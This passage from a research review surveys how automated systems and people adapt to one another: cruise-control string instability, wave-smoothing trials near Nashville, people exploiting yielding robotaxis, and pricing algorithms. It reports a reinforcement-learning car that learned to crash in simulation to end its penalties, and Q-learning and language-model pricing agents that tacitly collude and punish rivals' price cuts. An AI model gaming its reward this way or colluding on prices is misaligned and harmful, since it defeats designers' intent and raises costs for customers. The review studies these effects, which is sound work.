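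They then lined up seven cars of one model behind a lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h), each with its cruise control set to the shortest following distance. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, every car braked harder than the one ahead of it. The last fell below 25 mph, the speed at which its cruise control switches off, so its driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by about 23% per car. A simulation with the fitted values had predicted a somewhat smaller drop of 21 mph.

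This supports the claim that cars which behave well alone can behave badly together. It also qualifies the claim about testing, because Gunter and colleagues had already found the instability in tests with only two cars. If the software is fixed, a gain measured once applies to a line of any length, so engineers can predict this sort of interaction from a simple test that measures the gain. If the cars kept learning, their gain could change after the test.

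Even with string unstable cruise control, some slowdowns fade instead of growing into jams. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) had earlier studied a 2015 luxury electric car whose cruise control was also string unstable. In its model, lines of moderate length damped some disturbances. Human drivers amplify disturbances too, and the test of seven car models did not settle whether they do so more than cruise control.

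### Do newer systems do better?

Later tests, reviewed in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), mostly agree with these results. At a Swedish test track, five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react and showed clear signs of string instability. Ten cars at a Hungarian track were no more stable. In a trial on public roads, seven cars drove almost 500 km as a group, and lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that the researchers saw a risk of collision. Other drivers also kept cutting in.

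Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that the systems on sale are still not string stable. They attribute this to manufacturers putting comfort first, because a smooth ride usually means a slow response. However, the latest date their review gives for a test of a commercial system is 2021, so the tests are weak evidence about cars sold since then.

Better controllers exist, at least in simulation. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) took a recording of five commercial cars at the Swedish track, kept the leader's real speeds and replaced the four followers with simulated ones. Its new controller removed all the stop-and-go waves, but so did a standard linear controller with well-chosen settings. This suggests the basic mathematics isn't what holds manufacturers back. A real car also has to handle sensor delays, a slow engine response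 and hills.

Another remedy is to connect the cars by radio. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) explains that a message from one car can then reach all the others at once, so a car at the back needn't wait for the slowdown to reach it. Korbmacher and colleagues consider this the most effective solution in theory but are unsure whether it will be widespread soon.

### One controlled car among twenty

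Gains multiply along a line, so one car that passes on very little of a disturbance can make up for many that amplify it. If 20 drivers each enlarge an oscillation by 20%, together they multiply it by 38. A single car can cancel this by passing on less than about 3% of what reaches it. To do that, it has to hold a nearly steady speed and let the gap in front of it grow and shrink.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. People drove all the cars normally at first, and stop-and-go waves appeared within three minutes without any obstacle to cause them. The researchers then changed how one car was driven. In the first experiment, a program called FollowerStopper held the car at a speed chosen by an observer and slowed it only when the gap ahead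 got too short. In the second, a trained human driver did much the same by watching the speedometer. In the third, a program aimed for the car's average speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap. The researchers wrote both programs by hand, without reinforcement learning.

The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period under control.

| How the one car drove | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
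|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Averaging program | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

The best evidence that the controlled car made the difference is that the benefit disappeared when the control ended. After the trained driver went back to ordinary driving, fuel use rose from 17.0 to 21.6 litres per 100 km, almost the same as the 21.8 measured during the original waves. In the FollowerStopper experiment, raising the target speed from 27 to 29 km/h, faster than the traffic could go, brought a wave back, and lowering it again calmed the wave.

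The size of the effect is less certain. Picking the best period makes the effect look larger, and at the first speed the researchers tried, FollowerStopper cut fuel use by 27% instead of 43%. They also report only one run of each method. The other drivers were told to close any gap that opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves, and nobody could change lanes. On a motorway, other drivers may move into the gap that the controlled car needs to absorb a wave.

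The human driver's result also shows that much of the benefit came from the style of driving rather than from automation. This helps explain why commercial cruise control does so much worse. It tracks the car in front, while the successful methods partly ignored that car.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022 a group of universities and carmakers tried wave-smoothing with 100 cars in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system. A central computer estimated the traffic ahead and sent each car a target speed, and a controller in the car determined how to respond. The fleet included Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs, whose makers allowed different degrees of access to the cars' sensors and controls.

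Most of the cars were Nissans running a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues trained it in a simulated single lane (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, 2024). The lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24. The learning car came next, followed by 24 simulated human drivers whose settings made them amplify waves.

Jang and colleagues tried several versions of the reward. The first rewarded the self-driving car for saving its own fuel and accelerating gently, but the car learned to crash in the simulator because crashing ended the penalties. With the second, the car still crashed, and even when it saved fuel, the traffic as a whole saved none. The third also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the whole line improved by 20%. The researchers changed other parts of the training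 at the same time, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result fits the route-choice simulations, where the effect on human drivers also depended on what the designers rewarded.

The version used on the road controlled the car through its own adaptive cruise control. It could change only the set speed and the following gap, choosing among gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The factory system still handled braking and kept a safe distance.

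The researchers loaded the finished network into the cars, and it did not change during driving. Between morning drives, engineers repaired faults and could choose the next day's controller using data less than a day old. The fleet could therefore improve between releases, but only through changes people made.

### What the Nashville cars changed

Cameras on a 4.2-mile stretch recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but Jang and colleagues could not observe what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars. They also judged that traffic varied too much from day to day for a fair comparison. On Monday the Nissans mostly used their factory cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept most of the fleet off the road. The trained controller ran from Wednesday to Friday, with server faults on Wednesday and Thursday.

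Instead, they compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Speed variation and estimated fuel consumption were lowest close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance. In the slower traffic on Friday, the measured spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car, 29% lower than the 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

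One would expect this pattern if the cars were damping waves, but it could have other causes. The controlled cars drove in particular lanes, and more vehicles are close behind a controlled car in dense traffic, which is slower anyway. Average speed was lower near the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues expected this because their controller slows down to open a gap, but it complicates the fuel result. They estimated fuel use from each vehicle's speed and acceleration at each instant, and a slower car tends to burn less fuel per second even if it burns no less per kilometre.

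The team's 9% energy saving comes from simulation, with 4% of the cars controlled. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of the team's work, reports savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars on the road. Without a comparison group, those savings are harder to attribute to the controlled cars. Switching the controllers on and off at random times over many mornings would give a much better estimate.

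Reinforcement learning may not have been essential either. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used a hand-designed controller in the same trial. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, they report that one car using it in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles.

### Why the cars did not learn from one another

None of these trials had cars that learned from one another on the road. Such trials can measure how a given controller behaves among real drivers, with real brakes and delays, but they are much less suited to a controller that changes while in use.

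Time is one obstacle to learning in real traffic. The Nashville fleet drove for about three hours each morning for a week, far less than the simulated cars in Gigaflow needed to learn a difficult merge. Safety is another obstacle, because a learner improves partly by trying things that turn out badly. The early Nashville controllers crashed in the simulator, where the team could correct the reward and test the result before anyone sat in a car. A controller that kept learning in traffic would soon differ from the version that had passed the tests, although hard limits on speed and distance could reduce the danger.

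Measurement would also be harder if several cars were changing their policies in response to one another. The researchers struggled to isolate the effect of a network that stayed the same for three mornings. With several cars learning, they would also have had to work out which car's learning caused which change.

The closest thing to an exception is on the same motorway, but the agents control road signs instead of cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes using multi-agent reinforcement learning to set the speed limits on a series of signs along Interstate 24. The limit on one sign can affect traffic at the next, so the agents interact on a real road.

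Other researchers are working on cars that adapt after they leave the simulator. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), one such car has to damp oscillations in a line of human-driven vehicles, but it is the only learner.

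## Experiments and field studies on how people adapt to automated cars

The drivers around the Nashville cars had only a few mornings to get used to them, and many probably never noticed. Robotaxis are easy to recognise and stay in a city for years, so people who share the streets with them have time to learn how they behave. How people use that knowledge depends partly on what they stand to gain.

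### A car that always gives way

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran an experiment with a version of chicken. Put in traffic terms, its payoffs look like this, with your points first:

| | The other gives way | The other pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| You give way | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| You push on | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the other car gives way with probability y, pushing on earns you 100y points on average, and giving way earns 70y + 20(1 − y), or 20 + 50y. Pushing on earns more when y is above 0.4. Against a car that always gives way, pushing on earns 100 points and giving way earns 70.

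*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to crosswalks. As The Register (2016) summarised the argument when the paper first appeared online, pedestrians are careful around human drivers because a driver might run them over. But they know, or will learn from experience, that automated cars will yield to them.

A small calculation shows how much the car's reliability matters. Suppose that crossing at once saves a pedestrian a wait worth b, that being hit would cost c, and that the car fails to stop with probability p. Stepping out is then worth (1 − p)b − pc, which is positive when

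p < b/(b + c).

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian should wait for a driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 times, but could step out in front of a car that fails once in ten million. A car's safety record therefore also makes it easy to take advantage of. Makers can't easily let their cars become less safe, because some have promised to accept liability for collisions, as Maclean's points out.

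Millard-Ball expected this to be good for pedestrians and bad for the cars, which would be slow in busy city centres and might lose customers as a result. According to The Drive, Millard-Ball acknowledged that this conclusion depends on several assumptions. The car must be able to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard travels about 14 metres before stopping, so stepping out ten metres ahead of it is dangerous whether or not a human is driving. The pedestrian must also be able to tell automated cars from others, and on a street with both, a human driver may be in the next lane. City governments can change the incentives too. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball wrote that they could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or do the opposite and design more streets for people on foot.

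The assumption that the cars always yield has the least support. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that in one week Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop while he was using a marked crosswalk. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Pedestrians therefore have to show that they intend to cross, much as they do with human drivers.

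### How people treat cooperative machines

In Millard-Ball's account, pedestrians take advantage of the car because it yields more reliably than a person would. Karpus and colleagues asked whether people behave differently towards a machine that is as cooperative as a person. They recruited participants in the United States through an online labour market and told each one whether they were playing a game with a human or an AI. The AI cooperated at the same rates as people had in that game, so the incentives were the same in both cases.

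The experiments used five games, each played once. In Trust, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt follow their usual rules, and in stag hunt a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. In Reciprocity, the players take turns being kind, and at the end the first player decides whether to share four stars equally or keep them all.

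| Game | Choices observed (human, AI partner) | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 73, 77 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100, 101 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 104, 100 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 105, 100 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 49, 51 | 43% | 22% |

In Trust, 83% of second players had expected the AI to cooperate and 79% had expected it of a human, so distrust doesn't explain the gap. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because people treated AI and human partners about equally in Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner would have earned them less but put them ahead of that partner. People who kept all the stars in Reciprocity reported feeling much less guilty if their partner was an AI.

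The evidence is strongest for Trust, where the second player already knows that the other has cooperated. It is weaker for chicken, the game most like a merge or a crosswalk. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the results for chicken and the prisoner's dilemma would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. They later repeated Trust and chicken with new descriptions of the AI. The Trust result held with 422 more participants, but in chicken, with 214, more people cooperated with the AI than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this to both somewhat weaker exploitation and a more cautious, cooperative mood during the pandemic.

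In the game of chicken, a purely selfish player would have kept going against either a human or a machine, earning about 69 points on average instead of 55. Most people gave way to a human anyway, and somewhat fewer gave way to a machine. A robotaxi that yields more often than people do would face both this weaker restraint and the separate incentive that Millard-Ball described. However, a robotaxi often has a passenger, who loses time when somebody cuts it off, whereas the AI in some of the experiments earned money for an institution, but never for a particular person.

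The loss of restraint with AI varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran Trust and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played these games in the original study. In Trust, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, compared with 75% and 34% of Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of Japanese players cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

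The difference between the countries is better established than the absence of exploitation in Japan. The gap of ten percentage points in Trust is fairly large, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. According to LMU, the university in Munich where Jurgis Karpus works, Karpus has conjectured that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York. But they already operate in at least one American city, San Francisco, where Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) calls them as much a part of the streetscape as cable cars and fog.

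The machine's behavior can also matter. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents built on language models can get people to cooperate with them as they would with other people. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in groups of people and AI agents depends on what the members do, not on knowing which of them are machines. Traffic involves many parties at once, so laboratory games between pairs of strangers may underestimate cooperation in traffic.

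### Drivers near automated cars

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested how 18 people, driving their own cars on a closed course in the Netherlands, interacted with a car that only appeared to drive itself. When drivers could tell that it was supposed to be automated, they accepted smaller gaps in front of it and merged closer ahead of it after overtaking. Soni and colleagues thought the drivers might be exploiting the car.

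The largest set of real encounters comes from Waymo's sensors. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 25,906 nine-second recordings to study cut-ins, in which a human driver changes lanes in front of another vehicle. The recordings contained 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when cutting in ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of the others. Cut-ins ahead of the Waymo also tended to happen at higher speeds, but the gap was still about 1.7 metres shorter when only vehicles travelling at similar speeds were compared.

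Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that they wouldn't take in front of a person, or they may have correctly noticed that the Waymo brakes smoothly and judge a smaller gap to be safe. Some drivers may also have been overtaking a car that kept to the speed limit. In about nine out of ten cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, typically about 7 km/h faster, so the gap was not closing at that moment. Reckless exploitation also seems less likely because only 9.1% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo left less than 5 metres, compared with 14.4% of the others.

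The recordings do not show whether any of these drivers had learned from earlier encounters. Testing this would require comparing drivers in the same city at different times, or drivers who meet robotaxis daily with those who rarely do.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars keep at least two more metres of room when a vehicle alongside might cut in. That makes sense for any one encounter, but the extra room makes cutting in easier, so drivers might do it more often if every robotaxi left this room.

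Other studies find little or no exploitation. In a British pilot trial by TRL, a transport research organisation, a few participants said they felt more confident about pulling out in front of the automated car at a junction, but most judged the gap as they would with any other car. TRL cautioned that few people had enough experience of automated cars to treat them differently. In a simulator experiment, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* found significant changes in more than 90% of participants, but the changes varied from person to person.

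In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator and raised from 20% to 80% the chance that each new vehicle on the motorway was an automated truck. The share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. The drop came from the change in traffic, though it could easily be mistaken for growing caution. Drivers followed trucks at a longer distance than cars throughout, and with more trucks on the road they spent more of their time behind one. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change.

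This is good evidence against rapid adaptation in following distance, but it is little evidence about giving way, because a driver following a truck isn't competing with it over who goes first. Each participant also drove for only about half an hour, and most were under 30. Chen and colleagues cite another simulator study, by Reddy and colleagues in 2026, which suggested that people do follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones.

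### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

Companies noticed early that very cautious cars cause trouble. Fortune (2015) reported that the head of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, called its prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be", and that engineers were already teaching them to creep forward at stop signs. Fortune (2024) reported that residents of the Chinese city of Wuhan nicknamed Baidu's slow robotaxis "silly radishes" and blamed them for traffic jams. The article also described a motorcyclist swerving in front of a robotaxi and forcing it to brake.

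Waymo made a more visible change in 2025. In June, SFist (2025) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the company's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that assertive driving made the cars more predictable because they did what people expect of other drivers. In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted Margines's colleague Chris Ludwick as saying that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, where cars that are too passive become disruptive.

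The clearest change in Waymo's driving is at four-way stops. Bindley said in an interview carried by WUKY that Waymo cars used to let the other driver go whenever two cars arrived together, and that a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn. One regular passenger told Bindley she had stopped avoiding Waymo for trips downtown. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow traffic law and did not set out to make them bend it.

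These are anecdotes, and they aren't all consistent. In May 2026, an Axios reader was still describing Waymo cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars* recounts how, that November, a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and the officers closed it. An outsider can't tell whether the car's move was related to the push for assertiveness.

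### Two sides that adapt to each other

The chicken payoffs show how such changes can interact, even though no car learns while driving. Suppose that a fleet's cars give way in 95% of encounters. Other drivers would do better by pushing on, but habits change slowly and only 30% of drivers push on so far, so the company's records show 70% giving way. Against those drivers a car earns 70 points by pushing on and 55 by giving way, so the company's next release pushes on more often. If the new cars give way in only 30% of encounters, a driver earns 30 points by pushing on and 35 by giving way, and drivers gradually learn to give way.

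If the company had waited to retrain its cars until 80% of drivers were pushing on, the cars would have earned 20 points by pushing on and 30 by giving way, so after retraining they would have kept giving way. Which side ends up giving way depends on which adapts first. Similarly, when the opponent-shaping algorithms LOLA and M-FOS played chicken, the first to commit won.

The risky period comes just after the release. If the two sides choose independently, the share of encounters in which neither gives way rises from 1.5% (5% of 30%) to 21% (70% of 30%), and it stays high until drivers adapt. On a real road, most of these encounters would end in braking. But a driver or pedestrian who has spent a year learning that these cars always wait still expects them to, even though the whole fleet changed overnight. A simulator with realistic drivers could reveal the immediate jump before release.

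Karpus and colleagues warned of a version of this loop in 2021, in which machines that learn from people to expect less cooperation may become less cooperative themselves. The Waymo case fits only partly. Waymo changed its cars after long experience among human drivers, and people noticed. But its managers have talked about disruption and predictability, and Bindley was joking about the cars being tired of being taken advantage of. These reports also don't measure whether people now give way to Waymo cars more often. Repeating the cut-in comparison with recordings from before and after the change would be a good way to check.

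A company can also try to improve people's habits instead of adapting to them. Waymo told Fowler that its cars might not stop for a pedestrian if the cars beside them don't yield. According to Slashdot, Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that Waymo's cars could instead stop conspicuously, which might encourage other drivers to stop too. This would slow trips for Waymo's passengers, while much of the benefit would go to pedestrians crossing in front of other people's cars.

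## Markets where algorithms already learn from one another

Waymo and the people around its cars adapt to each other slowly, and outsiders see little of it. In some markets, this kind of mutual adaptation is further along. Many petrol stations, online shops and advertisers leave decisions to software that adjusts while in use, and their rivals often do the same. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Much of this software follows fixed rules, but some of it learns. Prices are also public, so economists can look for effects that nobody can yet measure on roads.

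Their main worry is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without ever agreeing to.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers with similar but not identical products. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price. Each seller remembers only the two prices charged in the last period.

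The sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the total profit it can expect if it charges price a after seeing the pair of prices s. There are 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the seller updates just one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

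Here s′ is the pair of prices just charged, and the maximum is the highest entry in the table for that pair. δ sets how much future profits count, and α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the entry moves. The seller doesn't model its rival as a learner, but the table includes the rival's last price, so the seller can learn how the rival tends to react.

The seller usually charges the price with the highest entry. To learn about other prices, it sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. In the main experiment, about two thirds of prices are still random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than 2% after a million.

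To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers act as one monopolist. The main experiment, with 1,000 runs, gave an average profit gain of 85%. Across a wide range of learning and exploration settings it was between 70% and 90%. Nobody had told the sellers to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. Learning took a long time, however. At a middle setting, the sellers' strategies needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle.

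### What happens after a price cut

To test whether high prices meant only that both sellers had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut.

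A made-up example shows why this keeps prices up. Suppose each seller earns 10 a period at the high price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 in the first period, then 6, then 8, and then 10 again. It gains 4 and then loses 6, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it had kept its price high. In the experiment, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

If punishment sustains the high prices, those prices should disappear when sellers can't punish or don't care about the future, and they mostly did. The profit gain fell to 16% when sellers gave the future little weight (δ = 0.35), and was also modest when they had no memory of past prices. Part of the remaining gain came from the price grid, which did not include the exact competitive price. The response to small price cuts also looks like punishment, because both sellers then priced below the original cut, which would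 be unlikely if prices were just drifting back to their resting level.

This is close to the tit-for-tat that learners reached in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That result counted as a success because it affected only the two players. In a market, customers pay higher prices when sellers cooperate this way.

The result survived several changes to the market, though the profit gain fell.

| Set-up | Profit gain |
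|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Trained sellers paired with new rivals, at first | about 20% |

The last row matters most for systems that companies train before release. Each seller had learned to cooperate with one rival, and most of what it had learned was useless with a different one. Profits in the new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but to a somewhat lower level than before.

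### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Critics accept that the prices are high but dispute the reason. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute such results to imperfect exploration. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) argues that sellers cannot learn collusion while they are still experimenting, because each faces a rival whose prices are largely random, and there is no point in punishing a random price. As exploration fades, both might stay at high prices because neither has tried undercutting often enough to discover that it is profitable.

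Several results support the critics. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explore enough don't collude. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that collusion also disappears if sellers update their Q-values synchronously, meaning that in each period they update the values for every price, not just the one they charged. *Learning to Charge More* proves that ordinary Q-learners can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability of this happening.

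Calvano and colleagues have a good reply to the simplest version of the criticism, because their sellers had hardly any profitable undercutting left to discover. In about half of the runs in their main experiment, each seller's behaviour was the best possible response to the other's. Averaged over all runs, the sellers gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned. In later work, they called collusion genuine if punishment sustains it and spurious if the sellers have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

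Both sides can be right, since sellers may reach high prices as their exploration fades and then sustain them through punishment. The difference matters as software improves, because better learning would eliminate spurious collusion but could preserve genuine collusion. The distinction is not clear-cut, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that broad families of reasonable algorithms can produce high prices without any threat of punishment, so high prices need not be a sign of poor design.

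The slowness of the learning is harder to dismiss. If a period lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods take eight years, and a million hourly price changes take 114. Calvano and colleagues note that profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle, and that firms can train their software in simulation first. But their experiment with new rivals shows that much of that training would be lost. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* has a better answer. It reports that more advanced algorithms learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* raises a more basic objection, that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

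### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. It studies German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database almost immediately. Learning software for setting prices became widely available in Germany in 2017.

The stations don't disclose whether they use it, so the researchers inferred this from changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same name. For each station, they looked for the week in which each of four things changed most sharply:

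- how many times a day it changed its price
- how fast it reacted to rivals' prices
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price). A better manager might buy the software and also run a more profitable station. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. The brand's policy affects what software a station gets but shouldn't depend on that station's manager.

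On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. Stations in those markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

This is the closest example in the field to the original argument's claim about testing. A trial of the software at one station, with competitors who still set prices the old way, would have shown no effect on the market's margins, because the effect appeared only when the rivals had the software too.

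In a January 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues also reported that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software. That delay fits software that slowly learns not to undercut, whereas a fixed rule would presumably have raised margins at once. But most adoption dates were in mid-2017 and the data ended in December 2018, so the researchers could have seen only about six months of higher margins in a typical market.

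### How far to trust the petrol result

The main weakness in this evidence is that nobody observed the software. A brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 without buying any learning software could have produced the same sudden changes and higher margins. A German trade magazine described software from one supplier, the Danish firm a2i, as available to German stations, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. A station that reacts to a neighbour's new software might also look like an adopter. The researchers doubt that this happened often, since in hundreds of two-station markets only one station showed signs of adoption.

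The most striking figure also comes from few markets, since only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets in the draft had two adopters. The estimates also changed between versions. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same colleagues put the rise in two-station markets at 28%, and the 2021 draft put it at 38%. The average effect on a station was 9% in both drafts and about 15% in the later account. In every version, one adopter had no effect and two had a large effect, and that consistency is more convincing than any of the percentages.

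It is less clear that the stations' software learned to collude the way Calvano's sellers did. In the draft, a typical station that began changing its prices more often went from six changes a day to nine. At nine a day, or about 3,300 a year, 850,000 changes would take around 260 years. If the software did learn within a year, it must have used a much faster method or a great deal of past data. According to the draft, a2i's published description of its algorithm doesn't mention experimentation.

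Algorithms could also have raised prices without learning to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when firms are competing. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, finds that the design of software from an outside developer can weaken competition. But Harrington's model predicts some effect even when only one firm adopts the software, and no such effect appeared in the German two-station markets. Stations that bought from the same supplier might also have coordinated through it. Clark and Ershov say that the data cannot be used to determine whether rivals used the same software, and they recommend that authorities carry out a census.

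Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that competition authorities look for explicit communication between competitors, because high prices alone rarely prove collusion. In 2019, a British expert panel said that the legal approach might have to change if further evidence emerged of algorithms coordinating on their own. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspect algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which was not possible with human managers. Forcing a price cut in the simulation would show whether the algorithm punishes rivals.

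### Language models that set prices

The objection about slowness doesn't apply to language models, because they don't start learning from nothing. A firm can describe the market in ordinary language, supply past prices and ask for the next one. The model can then adapt through in-context learning, without retraining. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews the main experimental study of such agents, which tested whether they too arrive at prices above the competitive level. According to the review, Q-learners need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, while language models avoid both problems and can work in many markets.

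In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), two sellers running OpenAI's GPT-4o set prices for only 300 rounds in a market modelled on Calvano's. The researchers compared a prompt that encouraged collusion with one that encouraged competition, and tested whether further training on moral preferences would reduce collusion. Prompts add a new difficulty in judging whether software colluded on its own, because a firm's wording could push a model towards high prices without anyone intending it.

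Most of these studies pair a model with a copy or near copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises this and tests whether collusion survives when the sellers differ, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In theory, tacit collusion needs sellers patient enough to value future profits over a quick gain, so one impatient seller could undermine it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the sellers run different language models. As with cars trained by self-play, results from identical copies may overstate how easily different companies' software would coordinate.

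None of this is field evidence yet, but the tools for real use exist. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint Anthropic published for building shopping and merchant agents with its Claude models.

### Automated bidding for advertisements

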